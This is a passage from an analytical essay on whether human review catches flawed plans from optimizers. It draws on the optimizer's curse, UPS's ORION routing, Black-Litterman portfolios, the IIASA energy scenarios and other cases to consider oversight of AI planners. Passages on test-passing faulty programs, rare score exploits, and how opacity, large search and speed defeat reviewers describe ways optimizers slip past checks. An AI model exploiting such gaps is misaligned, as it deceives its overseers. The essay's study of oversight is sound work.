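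More attempts can let through more bad answers even without ranking. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then ran more thorough tests on the programs that passed. With more attempts, a larger share of those programs were faulty, because the models soon solved the easy tasks and the hard ones remained. Suppose that on a hard task 1% of attempts are correct and 2% are faulty but pass. The chance of getting a program that passes is 3% after one attempt and 95% after 100, and two-thirds of the programs that pass are faulty.

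Stroebl and colleagues also found that when a faulty program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. Stronger models wrote fewer faulty programs that passed the tests, so newer models may justify more attempts, but making more attempts doesn't make the tests more accurate.

### The optimizer's curse

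The decision analysts Smith and Winkler had already shown in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate will be too high on average, even if no constraint is missing and the individual estimates are unbiased.

The proof is short. Let each option i have a true value μᵢ and an estimate Vᵢ. Call the option with the highest estimate k, and the option that is truly best b. Then

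Vₖ − μₖ ≥ V_b − μ_b,

because Vₖ is at least as high as V_b, and μₖ is no higher than μ_b. The right-hand side is the estimation error for one fixed option, so it averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the disappointment with the chosen option, must therefore average zero or more. It averages more than zero whenever estimation errors can lead to the wrong choice.

In the simplest example, several options are all worth zero, and their estimation errors are independent and normally distributed. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces these figures in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

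The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because errors are then less likely to change the choice. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper reported. A reader found an error in their simulation, and their 2007 correction raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart.

The choice may still be good, but people expect too much from it, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If every option is equally good, picking the one with the luckiest estimate harms only people who have already budgeted for the estimated profit.

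The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a judgment of what such options are usually worth before anyone analyses them. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate's error has standard deviation σ, the adjusted value for bell-shaped uncertainties is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (V − m).

Suppose projects of some kind are usually worth about 40, with a standard deviation of 10. Project A has an estimate of 60 with an error of 5, and project B has an estimate of 70 with an error of 20. The adjustment reduces A's estimate to 56 and B's to 46, so A is the better choice. If the prior and the error sizes are right, people who choose the option with the highest adjusted value will not be disappointed on average.

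Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to know these distributions. This is easier for an organization that has made many similar decisions than for one reviewing a one-off plan of a new kind, which has no past record to draw on. For example, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) uses priors based on data to correct the estimated effects of experiments that Meta selects for launch.

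The remedy also does little about a missing constraint. If all plans have the same prior and the same assumed error, the adjustment shrinks every estimate in the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. The factory's impossible $9,000 plan would get a lower estimate but still come first. To rank it lower, the analyst would have to know that its estimate was less reliable than the others, and so would already have to suspect the fault.

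A fresh measurement can do better. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on the optimizer's curse, shows that the bias disappears if people choose an option with one set of estimates and judge it with a second, independent set. A pilot run can supply the second estimate, but only if its errors are independent of the model's. A simulation built from the same equations would leave out the same constraint.

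### Opacity, search and speed

Opacity lowers s, because reviewers can see some faults only if they can trace a result back to its inputs. If opacity hides half of the visible defects in the example, the detection rate falls from 80% to about 43%, and the defective share after review rises from 2.7% to 7.3%. If defective plans always outscore sound ones, the highest-scoring of five plans is then defective 31% of the time instead of 13%.

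*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the underlying model produces it and on how many outputs are drawn. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 outputs has a 1% chance of turning up among 100 draws and is almost certain to turn up among 100,000. With best-of-n sampling, developers can at least set the number of draws, n, themselves.

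Speed lowers r because people can't read everything before it takes effect. It also increases the harm done before anyone corrects a fault. If a single fault causes the 94 defective outputs a day in the first example, finding it after two weeks leaves 1,316 to deal with.

Limits on a task can counter each effect:

| Change | Effect in the model | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque planner | Lower s | Build plans only from parts that reviewers understand |
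| Larger search | Higher n | Compare fewer plans, or don't always take the best |
| Faster use | Lower r and more harm before correction | Cap daily output, delay action, or start small |

If the system produces only the 1,000 outputs a day that people can read, released defects fall from 94 to 4, even with the weaker reviewers. Total output also falls by nine-tenths.

Limiting the search may sacrifice less, because the gains from search shrink quickly. If the scores of sound plans follow a bell curve, the best of five averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten averages 1.54. Going from five plans to ten adds 0.38 standard deviations to the score but raises the worst-case chance of choosing a defective plan from 13% to 24%. Gui and colleagues chose caps on n using answers already known to be right or wrong, then tested the caps on other answers. A planner with no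 such record would have to set the cap by judgment.

Another option is a quantilizer, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as a system that picks at random from, say, the top 1% of ordinary actions instead of taking the best. In the example, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of approvable plans would choose a defective one at most about 27% of the time, however many plans it generated. If it picked from the top 1%, every plan in that group could be defective.

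Limiting the search can't bring the risk below 2.7%, the defective share when n is 1. Reducing it further requires a check that finds defects reviewers miss when they read a plan. If a pilot exposed half of the 24 defective plans that the reviewers approved, the share would fall to 1.3%.

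## Cases in which review or a pilot stopped a bad plan

In 2003 UPS began developing software to plan the order of each US driver's daily stops. The first version saved money in laboratory tests but failed when tried on the road, before UPS required any driver to use it. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, describe from inside the company what went wrong and how they fixed it.

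### Routes that drivers couldn't use

A typical UPS driver makes 140 to 160 stops a day. Before UPS introduced its ORION software, an industrial engineer drew a "base route" through all the streets of an area, and that route stayed in use for two years or more. Drivers roughly followed it and made their own adjustments. ORION had to find a cheaper order of stops that still met promised delivery times. It also had to be fast, because UPS doesn't know exactly which packages a van holds until workers have loaded it, and the driver then leaves immediately. One idle minute per driver per day would cost the company $15 million a year.

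Exact methods took too long, so the team wrote a metaheuristic, a procedure that searches for a good solution without proving it is the best. When laboratory tests showed savings, UPS sent out staff from operations research, industrial engineering and delivery operations. They loaded the stops from a real route into a tablet, drove the recommended order in a car, and simulated serving each customer. If traffic put them behind schedule for a later delivery, the tablet calculated a new route. After several months of tests and improvements, they concluded that drivers couldn't use the routes. UPS halted the tests and said it would close the project unless the team could prove its value within 12 months.

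The routes changed from day to day, so drivers couldn't rely on habits such as avoiding a school when classes end. The algorithm didn't account for how workers had loaded the van, so drivers would have had to search for packages. It also put some business deliveries near the end of the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting packages from those customers. The maps showed some customers in the wrong place, and some travel times were badly wrong.

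Most of these faults were missing constraints. The base route had kept deliveries in roughly the order of the packages on the shelves, so nobody had needed to state that order as a rule until an optimizer replaced the route. The map errors were wrong data that the algorithm treated as true, like Dantzig's vinegar. The team needed a car to test for these because a computer test that uses the optimizer's map will repeat its errors, while a car driving the route will arrive late if the map is wrong.

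### How UPS repaired the model

The second attempt began with a single route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. UPS had delivered packages for about a century, but it had few rules for what made a route good. Everyone agreed that routes should be consistent, but the team argued so much over what this meant that progress stopped. They then spent months building routes by hand and realized that the base route could provide the consistency they wanted.

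From past deliveries, they worked out how early and how late each customer would come if a driver followed the base route. One customer might be third on one day and tenth on another, depending on who else had packages. Let D be the customer's position in a new route, and L and U the lower and upper bounds. The algorithm in effect adds this penalty to the cost of the route:

a · max(0, L − D) + b · max(0, D − U),

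where a and b are the costs of being one position too early or too late. With bounds of 3 and 10, a customer in position 12 adds 2b. The algorithm may therefore break a bound if doing so saves enough elsewhere. Planners can change the bounds, for example to keep routes closer to the base route at Christmas, when vans are full.

The team also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, because both make accidents more likely. To fix the maps, UPS bought a commercial map database and corrected it with GPS readings from its vans and the drivers' handheld devices.

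In October 2007, after about ten months of testing and refinement, the team took UPS's vice president of industrial engineering on a demonstration ride. Halfway through, he stopped the ride and asked whether the company had spent years telling its drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it.

Good plans can look wrong too. UPS's ORION may send a driver past three houses and back again later, because stopping on the first pass would make the whole day longer. Jack Levis, who championed the project, told the mapping software company Esri that drivers hate this. Driving a route and counting the miles is a fairer test than judging it by appearance alone, which would have led a reviewer to reject some of the best routes along with the bad ones.

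### From 21 drivers to 55,000

UPS first used the repaired system at a small center in York, Pennsylvania, then at two more centers, then at another eight. It also invited senior drivers to "beat the computer", which helped it find business rules to add to the algorithm, according to Trellis, a news site about sustainable business. Holland and colleagues give the number of drivers using ORION each year:

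| Year | Drivers |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 21 |
| 2009 | 68 |
| 2010 | 268 |
| 2011 | 268 |
| 2012 | 1,697 |
| 2013 | 7,150 |
| 2014 | 20,094 |
| 2015 | 38,456 |
| 2016 (planned) | 55,000 |

Preparing one route for ORION took a member of the deployment team six days on average, including map corrections and training. The first estimate had been 17 days, which made the project hard to justify. At six days each, 55,000 routes come to 330,000 days of work, and UPS had 700 people doing this full time. UPS put the total cost of ORION at $295 million, more than three-quarters of it for testing and deployment, according to BSR's *Looking Under the Hood* (2016), a case study that draws on interviews with UPS staff. By December 2015, ORION had saved $320 million. A finance group within UPS that had no stake in the project verified the savings.

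Before a center could start, its managers had to update their data and check their base routes. Each driver took two simulated rides in their own van. The deployment team could move on only after the center had shown better results for at least two weeks. Users who didn't understand a route could press a key to send it to the operations research group, which analyzed it and replied.

Drivers still had some freedom to depart from the plan. The trade newspaper Transport Topics reported in *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* (2016) that UPS encouraged them to use their own judgment when they saw a better order of stops. But Levis told Esri that UPS also measured whether drivers followed or overrode the solution. TDU, a dissident group in the drivers' union, warned them about the system in *Meet ORION* (2014). It said the company's target was 85% adherence and accused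 managers of harassing people who fell short.

TDU is a hostile source, but its account of the target fits what Levis said. It also relayed drivers' complaints that ORION had directed them the wrong way down one-way streets and across divided roads they couldn't cross. If those reports are accurate, some faults remained after all the preparation, and drivers had to catch them. TDU also complained that drivers might never run a route the same way twice, so the position bounds hadn't made routes as regular as some drivers wanted.

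UPS had a good reason to discourage overrides. On average, ORION's adjustments to the base route were better than the drivers' own, so drivers who returned to their old habits would lose the savings. However, a target for following the plan encourages drivers to follow it even when it is bad.

### A readable plan, a readable model or a slow rollout

Drivers could judge ORION's output without reading the algorithm, which UPS keeps as a trade secret. A route is a list of addresses in order, and someone who knows the streets can often see what is wrong with it. Faults that don't show on the list, such as a wrong travel time, become obvious when someone drives the route. People caught the first version's failures because they could read its plans and easily try them out.

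The readable model helped more with fixing the faults than with finding them. Engineers had written the costs and constraints, so they could respond to a complaint about zigzagging by adding a penalty for it. If a neural network had produced the routes, the team in the car would probably have found the same faults, but the engineers would have had no single penalty to adjust.

The first version never reached a rollout, so the slow rollout helped only with problems that appeared later. BSR reports that performance dropped significantly at early sites once the deployment team left, because managers there still compared drivers' results with each driver's past results. UPS could change its measurements while the system was still small. If it had started with all 55,000 drivers, it would have had the same problem at every site at once.

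UPS also had as many reviewers as plans. Each driver has to carry out the route and will notice many of its faults on the way, so the share of plans reviewed (r in the earlier model) stays near 1 however many routes ORION produces. A bad route also affects only one van for one day. A company that had a few office staff approve all 55,000 routes each morning would lose most of this protection, even if every route were just as readable.

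UPS had all these advantages at once, so its experience can't show how well the check would have worked if one had been missing. Holland and colleagues concede that, even with all of them, ORION misses many things a person would easily notice, and that some drivers can do better.

### Portfolios that managers refused

An investment portfolio is also easy to read, since it is a list of assets with the share of the money to put in each. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed mean-variance optimization, which looks for the highest expected return at a given level of risk. If w is the list of shares, μ the assets' expected returns, Σ a table of how much their returns vary and move together, and λ the investor's dislike of risk, the optimizer maximizes

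wᵀμ − (λ/2) · wᵀΣw.

Many investment managers refused to use the results of portfolio optimizers. In the mid-1970s, a client asked the analyst Richard Michaud for an optimized fund of European shares, and the optimizer put 33% of it in Austria. Experienced institutional investors considered this absurd and the project ended, as Michaud recounts on the website of his company, New Frontier Advisors. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) attributed such results to optimizers' tendency to maximize the effects of errors in their inputs. He wrote that an optimizer without constraints can do worse than dividing the money equally.

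In the Goldman Sachs report *Global Asset Allocation With Equities, Bonds, and Currencies*, Black and Litterman (1991) tested the method on the bonds and shares of seven countries. They used average returns since 1975 as forecasts and banned short positions, which are bets against an asset, counted as negative holdings. The optimizer put 88.8% of the portfolio in Japanese bonds, 7.6% in German bonds and nothing in the other 12 assets.

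The ban on short positions covered bonds and shares but not currencies. Without the ban, the portfolio had a short position in German currency worth 79% of its value. With the ban, this grew to 160%, alongside a long position in French currency of 115%. Dantzig's limit on bran had a similar result, bringing molasses into the diet.

An example with invented numbers shows how a small error can produce such extremes. Suppose two assets have the same expected return and the same volatility σ of 10%, so the best split is half and half. An analyst overestimates the first asset's return by one percentage point, written δ = 0.01. If ρ is the correlation between the two assets, the optimizer gives the first one a share of

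½ + δ / [2λσ²(1 − ρ)].

With λ set to 5, the results are:

| Correlation | First asset | Second asset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 250% | −150% |

When two assets move almost together, buying one and shorting the other seems nearly riskless, so the optimizer takes a huge position based on a tiny apparent advantage. Errors of one percentage point in estimated returns are also hard to avoid. American shares had a volatility of 16.1% a year in Black and Litterman's data, so even with almost 17 years of returns, the standard error of the average annual return is about 3.9 percentage points.

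Black and Litterman then started from a balanced portfolio and changed two forecasts slightly. The investor now expected American bond yields to fall by a hundredth of a percentage point over three months instead of rising by the same amount, and American shares to rise by 2.7% instead of 3.3%. The allocation to American bonds rose from 16.3% to 112.9%, and the portfolio took a short position of 42.4% in Canadian bonds, although the investor had no opinion about Canada. The two countries' bonds had a correlation of 0.82, so the Canadian position probably cancelled much of the risk of the American one.

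### Pulling the optimizer back toward the market

The repair began with better default forecasts. Black and Litterman calculated the expected returns at which investors as a whole would want to hold exactly the assets that exist. With these as inputs, the optimizer recommends the market portfolio, which holds each asset in proportion to its total value. Investors then add whatever opinions they have and how confident they are in each. For one opinion, the new forecasts are

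π + τΣPᵀ · (PτΣPᵀ + Ω)⁻¹ · (Q − Pπ),

where π is the list of default returns, P marks the assets that the opinion concerns, Q is the return it predicts for them, Ω is the uncertainty of the opinion, and τ scales the uncertainty of the defaults.

In their example, assets A, B and C all have a default return of 1% and tend to move together, with A the most volatile. If an investor is certain that A will beat B by two percentage points, the forecasts become 3.9% for A, 1.9% for B and 2.9% for C. The forecast for C rises although the investor said nothing about it, because whatever lifts A that far above B would probably lift C too. If the investor is less certain, the forecasts are 3.3%, 1.7% and 2.5%.

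In the seven-country model, a favorable opinion about American bonds now raises the forecast for Canadian bonds too, so the optimizer is less likely to bet on one against the other. The size of this correction depends on the asset, so it can also change which assets rank highest, unlike the simplest version of Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse.

Goldman Sachs kept a human check after the repair. Bevan and Winkelmann (1998), in *Using the Black-Litterman Global Asset Allocation Model*, describe how the bank produced the bond portfolios it had published since 1995. After each optimization, staff checked whether the risks were spread out and came from their strongest opinions. If not, they changed the weights on those opinions and ran the model again. This check catches portfolios that don't reflect the staff's beliefs, but it is less likely to catch a mistaken belief. People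 who adjust the inputs until the result looks right may also remove only the faults they can see.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the extremes. In *Extreme mean-variance solutions*, Grauer (2009) argues that missing constraints matter more than estimation errors. The Japanese bonds suggest that banning short positions alone isn't enough, though Grauer also calls for better forecasts and a specific risk tolerance for each investor.

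The analyst Mark Kritzman went further and dismissed talk of error maximization as hype, which Michaud (2019) disputes in *Comment on: Kritzman*. The two-asset example gives Kritzman some support, because the portfolio of 250% and −150% looks far worse than it is. With a correlation of 0.95, it has the same expected return as an even split, and its volatility is 11.7%, against 9.9% for the even split. If the true correlation is 0.8, however, its volatility is 15.8%. The managers' refusals therefore don't prove that every portfolio they rejected would have done badly, and Michaud doesn't report how the Austrian one would have performed.

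Both repairs tied the optimizer to existing practice, either the base route or the market portfolio. This is sensible if that practice is sound, because it brings in constraints that nobody has managed to write down. It also makes plans look familiar, so a reviewer's approval becomes weaker evidence that they are good. An optimizer working on a new kind of task has no established practice to stay close to.

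### Why success stories can't give a catch rate

These accounts come from people with an interest in them. Five UPS employees wrote the ORION paper for a competition run by INFORMS, which now presents ORION as one of its success stories. Michaud's company sells an alternative to the standard optimizer, and Black and Litterman's employer offered their model to clients, so all three had reason to emphasize how badly the standard method behaved. These interests don't make the figures wrong. The UPS employees are frank about their first failure, and anyone with the data can repeat Black and Litterman's calculations.

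The larger problem is selective publication. UPS would have had little reason to write about ORION's unusable routes if it had closed the project at the end of its 12 months, and it couldn't have written about a bad route that the team approved and nobody noticed. To estimate a detection rate, researchers need to know how many defective plans reviewers examined, including the ones they approved. Neither case gives that number, and surveys of how often analysts validated their models can't provide it.

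Selective publication could make reviewers look much better at catching bad plans than they are. Suppose reviewers catch half of all bad plans, and organizations publish one in five of the catches but one in a hundred of the misses. Catches would then make up 95% of the published cases. If reviewers caught only a tenth of the bad plans, catches would still make up 69%.

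## Cases in which classical review fell short

In the 1980s, researchers examined a series of operations research projects and found that the analysts had done little validation. People may have looked over plans without recording it, but the textbook sequence was clearly not routine in these projects. *In search of a valid view of model validation for operations research* (1993), the introduction to a journal's special issue, makes a different criticism, that validation had traditionally focused on whether analysts did their work correctly and neglected whether it was the right work to do.

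### Checking on a modeller's budget

Lack of money was one reason for the neglect. Marcuse, Pilati and Sparrow built linear models of American industry's energy use for the US Department of Energy. In *Validation Issues* (1979), they report that checking and development came out of the same budget and that nearly every project was short of funds, so modellers were tempted to skimp on checking.

For their steel model, Marcuse and colleagues had an inventor's cost and performance figures for a new blast furnace that also turned coal into gas. The figures made the furnace look extremely attractive, but steel companies said it wouldn't work as advertised. The department believed the companies, so the modellers added a constraint that kept the furnace out of every plan. This may well have prevented a mistake, since an optimizer picks whichever option has the most flattering data. But nobody had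 tested the furnace, so checking couldn't settle who was right, and Marcuse and colleagues expected the dispute to last until someone built a pilot plant.

Marcuse and colleagues also ran the model on the years 1973 to 1976. Total energy use came within 10% of the real figure, but energy use per ton of steel moved in the wrong direction when output changed. Steelmakers have to keep blast furnaces hot even when orders are low, so they use more energy per ton in a slump, and a linear model can't reproduce this. Marcuse and colleagues decided that the flaw didn't matter, because the model's users wanted to compare technologies over years of steadily growing demand. That was reasonable for those users, but someone who later used the model to study recessions, knowing only about the 10%, would have been badly misled.

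By then, governments were using such models to make policy. Gass (1983), in *Decision-Aiding Models*, notes that this shift from operational problems led both analysts and users to question whether the methods of operations research were adequate. A factory manager can compare a plan with last month's output, but an official choosing an energy policy for the next 30 years has no similar record to check against and can't run a pilot. The official therefore depends on what the analyst discloses about the model's assumptions and limits.

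US agencies responded by asking outsiders to assess the models. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, reviewed the government's main energy model in 1976 and later drafted general guidelines for model evaluation. *Guidelines for Model Evaluation* (Gass and Thompson, 1980) is a shortened version. But Marcuse and colleagues pointed out that most people qualified to assess the models were modellers themselves, and so were competing with the organizations whose work they judged.

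### The IIASA energy scenarios

The most thorough outside check of the period was of a study by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which is near Vienna and had members from both sides of the Cold War. Between 1973 and 1980, its energy program spent about $6.5 million and more than 225 person-years studying the world's future energy supply. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), contained a high and a low scenario for the years up to 2030. It drew conclusions from these that it called robust, including one that implied building a nuclear power plant every few days for 50 years.

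The supply figures came from MESSAGE, a linear program that minimized the total cost of meeting a given energy demand. Each run needed about 1,600 constraint variables and 2,600 activity variables, though many were zero or didn't change between runs.

Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study the energy models, but he was so troubled by what he found that he dropped his planned work to investigate them. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (1983), he reports that he could reproduce most of the supply results with a hand calculator. He took as much of the cheapest source of electricity as its limit allowed, then moved on to the next cheapest until he had met the demand. For the region that included Western Europe and Japan, this gave the same electricity supply as the high scenario up to 2010. His figures for coal and natural gas matched for the whole 50 years.

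The limits therefore determined nearly all of the result. They were often so tight that MESSAGE had practically one plan to choose from. The IIASA team had set them by judgment and described some of them as "guesstimates". Keepin's *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984) and an article by Brian Wynne in the same journal made this criticism widely known.

Where MESSAGE did have a choice, tiny differences in cost could decide it. The table gives the assumed cost of electricity in 1975 dollars per kilowatt-year. The last column adds 16% to the nuclear costs.

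| Source | While cheap uranium lasts | After it runs out | After it runs out, nuclear 16% dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Ordinary (light water) reactor | 136 | 146 | 169 |
| Fast breeder reactor | 143 | 143 | 166 |
| Coal | 152–154 | 152–154 | 152–154 |

A fast breeder reactor produces more fuel than it consumes, so the price of uranium hardly affects its costs. In the high scenario for the European and Japanese region, cheap uranium ran out around 2005, which made breeders 2% cheaper than ordinary reactors. The plan then added breeders as fast as the limits allowed and phased out ordinary reactors. That date depended on a guess about uranium deposits. Keepin calculated that in the low scenario for Latin America, raising the cheap share of the region's uranium from 1.6% to 8.7% would eliminate breeders.

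He then tested the low scenario for the United States and Canada by raising nuclear costs by 16% and the limit on coal mining by 7%. Nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 fell from 77% to zero, and coal's rose from 8% to 85%.

A what-if analysis should have exposed this, but the one the IIASA team published doubled the cost of all electricity sources at once, which left their ranking unchanged. A 1975 IIASA report had varied the costs separately in an early version of the model and found that a technology's share could range from zero to over 70%. Keepin found no mention of that result in the later documentation.

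### The modellers' reply

Wolf Häfele had led the energy program, and Hans-Holger Rogner had worked on its models. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, Häfele and Rogner (1984) replied that Keepin had misunderstood the purpose of the models. They said they had used them to keep a huge number of assumptions consistent with one another, never to forecast. They already knew that a linear program switches from one option to another for the slightest advantage. They argued that the hard part had been working out the limits, such as how much coal Europe could mine and how much its ports could handle. In their view, Keepin could do the rest on a calculator only because other people had already worked out those limits.

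They also found errors in Keepin's calculations. In a discussion at IIASA, he had argued that if nuclear power were slightly more expensive, coal would supply most of the electricity in the European and Japanese region. But coal mining and imports there were already at their limits, so this shift was impossible, and running MESSAGE would have shown this at once. In the North American test, his 7% referred to total coal over 50 years, but by 2030 his annual limit was almost 40% above the original.

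Häfele and Rogner reran MESSAGE with nuclear costs 16% higher and a coal limit 7% higher in each year. The new run still included 160 gigawatt-years of nuclear electricity in 2030, which corrects Keepin's claim that nuclear power would disappear. But the original figure was 491, so a 16% rise in cost still removed two-thirds of it. Coal's contribution rose sevenfold. With Keepin's coal limits, only 17 gigawatt-years of nuclear electricity remained.

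On breeders, they accepted that the difference in cost was small. They defended the result with a conclusion from another part of the study, that ordinary reactors would use up the available uranium soon after 2020 or 2030. That may have been a good reason to expect breeders, but it didn't come from the linear program. The two sides disagreed less on this point than their tone suggests.

Leo Schrattenholzer, a member of the original team, reassessed the scenarios in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1993). He found that the low scenario came close to the world's actual energy use up to 1990, but that its figure for nuclear energy in 2020 was at least three times the median of the projections available in 1992. The total supports the team's assumptions about demand, which Keepin had accepted for the sake of argument, while the nuclear figure belongs to the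 supply side, which he had attacked. IIASA's own simpler model of how energy sources replace one another had given a warning by suggesting that nuclear power's early growth was unusually fast.

### A linear program for every national forest

The US Forest Service used a linear program called FORPLAN to draw up plans for the national forests under a 1976 law. Kent, Bare and colleagues (1991), in *Natural Resource Land Management Planning Using Large-Scale Linear Programs*, describe how teams from several disciplines used it. The agency placed operations research analysts in nearly all of its 121 forest headquarters. *National Forest Planning is Promoting US Forest Service Acceptance of Operations Research* reports that, after some early criticism, middle managers were coming to see the models and the analysts as valuable.

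FORPLAN was too large for most people to follow, even though each variable, as in other linear programs, stood for something a forester could name, such as cutting the timber on a certain tract in a certain decade. In a 1990 review, the US Forest Service conceded that its planning systems were in many cases complex and often difficult to use and understand. It reported that many participants thought the process too technical and expensive, and that some thought it took too long for the public to take part effectively.

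FORPLAN's objective also caused trouble, because it maximized outputs that planners could quantify. The model grew out of one for scheduling timber harvests, and timber is easier to quantify than the look of a hillside or the health of a stream. Planners could protect these with constraints, but only after deciding how to measure them and how much of each was enough.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, recorded numerous appeals and lawsuits against the forest plans from environmentalists, businesses and local governments. Unlike many critics of large models, these groups could delay or block a plan. But their challenges came after years of work on the plan, and an analyst can't tell from a lawsuit which line of the model to change. Because the groups had opposing interests, some of the dispute was probably about what the forests were for, which a clearer model wouldn't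 have settled.

### Fire companies in New York

In 1968, with demand for fire services soaring, the New York City Fire Department and the New York City-Rand Institute began to study how many fire companies the city needed and where to put them. According to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others in November 1972. In areas with many fires, it also began sending fewer companies in the initial response to alarms that seemed less serious.

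The city based the closures and moves partly on a model of travel time. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) lists four inputs: the area of a region, the number of companies stationed there, the alarm rate, and the total time that companies spend on each alarm. Models of this kind rest on a square-root law. If n companies cover an area A, alarms arrive at a rate λ, and each alarm takes up s company-hours, then λs companies are busy on average. The average distance to the nearest free company is roughly proportional to

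√[A / (n − λs)].

Suppose a district has ten companies. (The numbers are invented.)

| Companies busy | Free before a closure | Free after it | Increase in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 7% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 15% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 41% |

The formula accounts for workload, but only the average. If two companies are usually busy, a planner will expect the closure to add 7%, but it will add far more on a night when eight are busy.

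Planners used the predicted times to find areas where they could close a company and still keep travel times as good as in other areas with similar hazards. This saves money and evens out service, but it treats travel time as the goal. RAND's analysts knew that travel time was a substitute. In *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, Carter and Ignall (1970) discuss using internal measures in place of broader ones, and how to handle loss of life and other important but rare events.

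RAND had validated the model's travel-time predictions in New York, but that check couldn't show how much more of a building burns, or how many more people die, when an engine arrives 30 seconds later.

Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, blame the fires that destroyed much of the South Bronx in the 1970s largely on the cuts that RAND recommended. Segregation by Design's *The Bronx*, a less scholarly account, claims that RAND's data were sparse and biased, and that its estimates of how fast a fire company from Harlem could reach the South Bronx ignored the river between them. The four inputs do leave out rivers, though RAND also had a simulation that may have handled geography differently. *The Bronx* also suggests that RAND was incompetent rather than malicious, and describes its report as a selective justification for closures.

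The modellers replied in a journal in 1980 with *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*. They wrote that the Wallaces were repeating allegations they had been making for more than three years, and that the charges had little to do with the article that had prompted them, which was about passing the models on to other agencies. The second objection may be fair, but it doesn't address whether the closures made the fires worse.

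Demand was rising sharply before the first closures, so the closures can't have started the rise, though they could have added to it. To estimate how much, researchers would need to compare neighbourhoods that lost companies with similar ones that did not, and allow for other causes such as arson and abandoned buildings.

### Tools for inspecting large models

Delta's aircraft model had about 40,000 constraints. Reading them all at a minute each would take almost 17 working weeks, and the reader would still have to work out how the constraints affect one another. By 1991, according to *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs*, the bottleneck had shifted from solving large linear models to formulating them correctly.

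A common symptom of a badly formulated model is that no plan satisfies every constraint. This happened more often as models grew, and *Computer codes for the analysis of infeasible linear programs* (1996) reports that commercial software had begun to include tools for finding the cause. These tools look for an irreducible set of conflicting constraints, which can't all hold together but could if any one were dropped.

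Suppose the gizmo and widget factory has promised customers at least 600 gizmos and 250 widgets. These two promises and the factory's three resource limits make five constraints, and no plan meets them all. One simple way to find which constraints explain the conflict is to have a program leave out each one in turn. If the remaining constraints still conflict, the one left out isn't needed to explain the problem, and the program discards it for good. Otherwise, the program puts it back.

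| Constraint left out | Do the others still conflict? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7G + W ≤ 630 | Yes | Discard |
| G + ⅔W ≤ 708 | No | Keep |
| 0.1G + 0.25W ≤ 135 | Yes | Discard |
| G ≥ 600 | No | Keep |
| W ≥ 250 | No | Keep |

Anyone can check that the three remaining constraints conflict, because making 600 gizmos and 250 widgets takes 600 + ⅔ × 250, or about 767 units of the second resource, and the factory has 708. In a model with 40,000 constraints, narrowing the search to three makes the problem much easier to find. A large model may contain several sets of conflicting constraints, so *Finding a Useful Subset of Constraints for Analysis* describes ways to find a small one, which is easier to understand.

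The three lines don't show which of them is wrong. The factory may need more of the resource, or somebody may have typed 600 instead of 500. *How to Analyze the Results of Linear Programs* calls the three lines an "isolation" and reserves "diagnosis" for an explanation of the conflict. Fixing one conflict may also reveal another. If the factory bought enough of the second resource, the orders would still need 670 units of the first, and the factory has only 630.

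Harvey Greenberg, an American operations researcher, built this kind of help into a program called ANALYZE. Chinneck (2021) credits him with practical tools for tracing a fault to a small part of a large model and explaining it in terms people can understand. ANALYZE could also help with models that had a solution. *The ANALYZE rulebase for supporting LP analysis* (1996) notes that users ask "Why...?" more often than "What if...?", for instance why a quantity in the plan has the value it does.

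A missing constraint produces no conflict, so the search for conflicting constraints can't find it. When the analyst in the earlier example forgot the factory's second resource, the model still had a solution, with 900 gizmos and no widgets. Asking why the plan stops at 900 would show that only the first resource limits it. Someone who knows the factory might then ask about the second, but the tool can't supply that knowledge.

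### What better inspection would have changed

Opacity explains much of what went wrong with FORPLAN and part of what went wrong at IIASA. IIASA's scenarios were hard to check mainly because outsiders lacked the details. An earlier critic of the models had to work without the full documentation. Keepin, who had a 570-page volume of documentation and the computer printouts, needed only a calculator. A tool that answered "why" questions could have traced the scenarios' reliance on breeder reactors to the uranium price in minutes. Publishing the numbers inside a neural network wouldn't let anyone trace its plans this way.

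The New York model was simple, with four inputs that any fire officer could understand. The dispute was about harm that travel time doesn't measure, so reading the model more closely would have helped only if it had led someone to ask for a measurement of that harm. The same problem arose in FORPLAN with everything in a forest that planners couldn't easily count. Making an AI planner fully readable wouldn't solve it either. Experiments have since tested whether readable models help people catch even visible errors.

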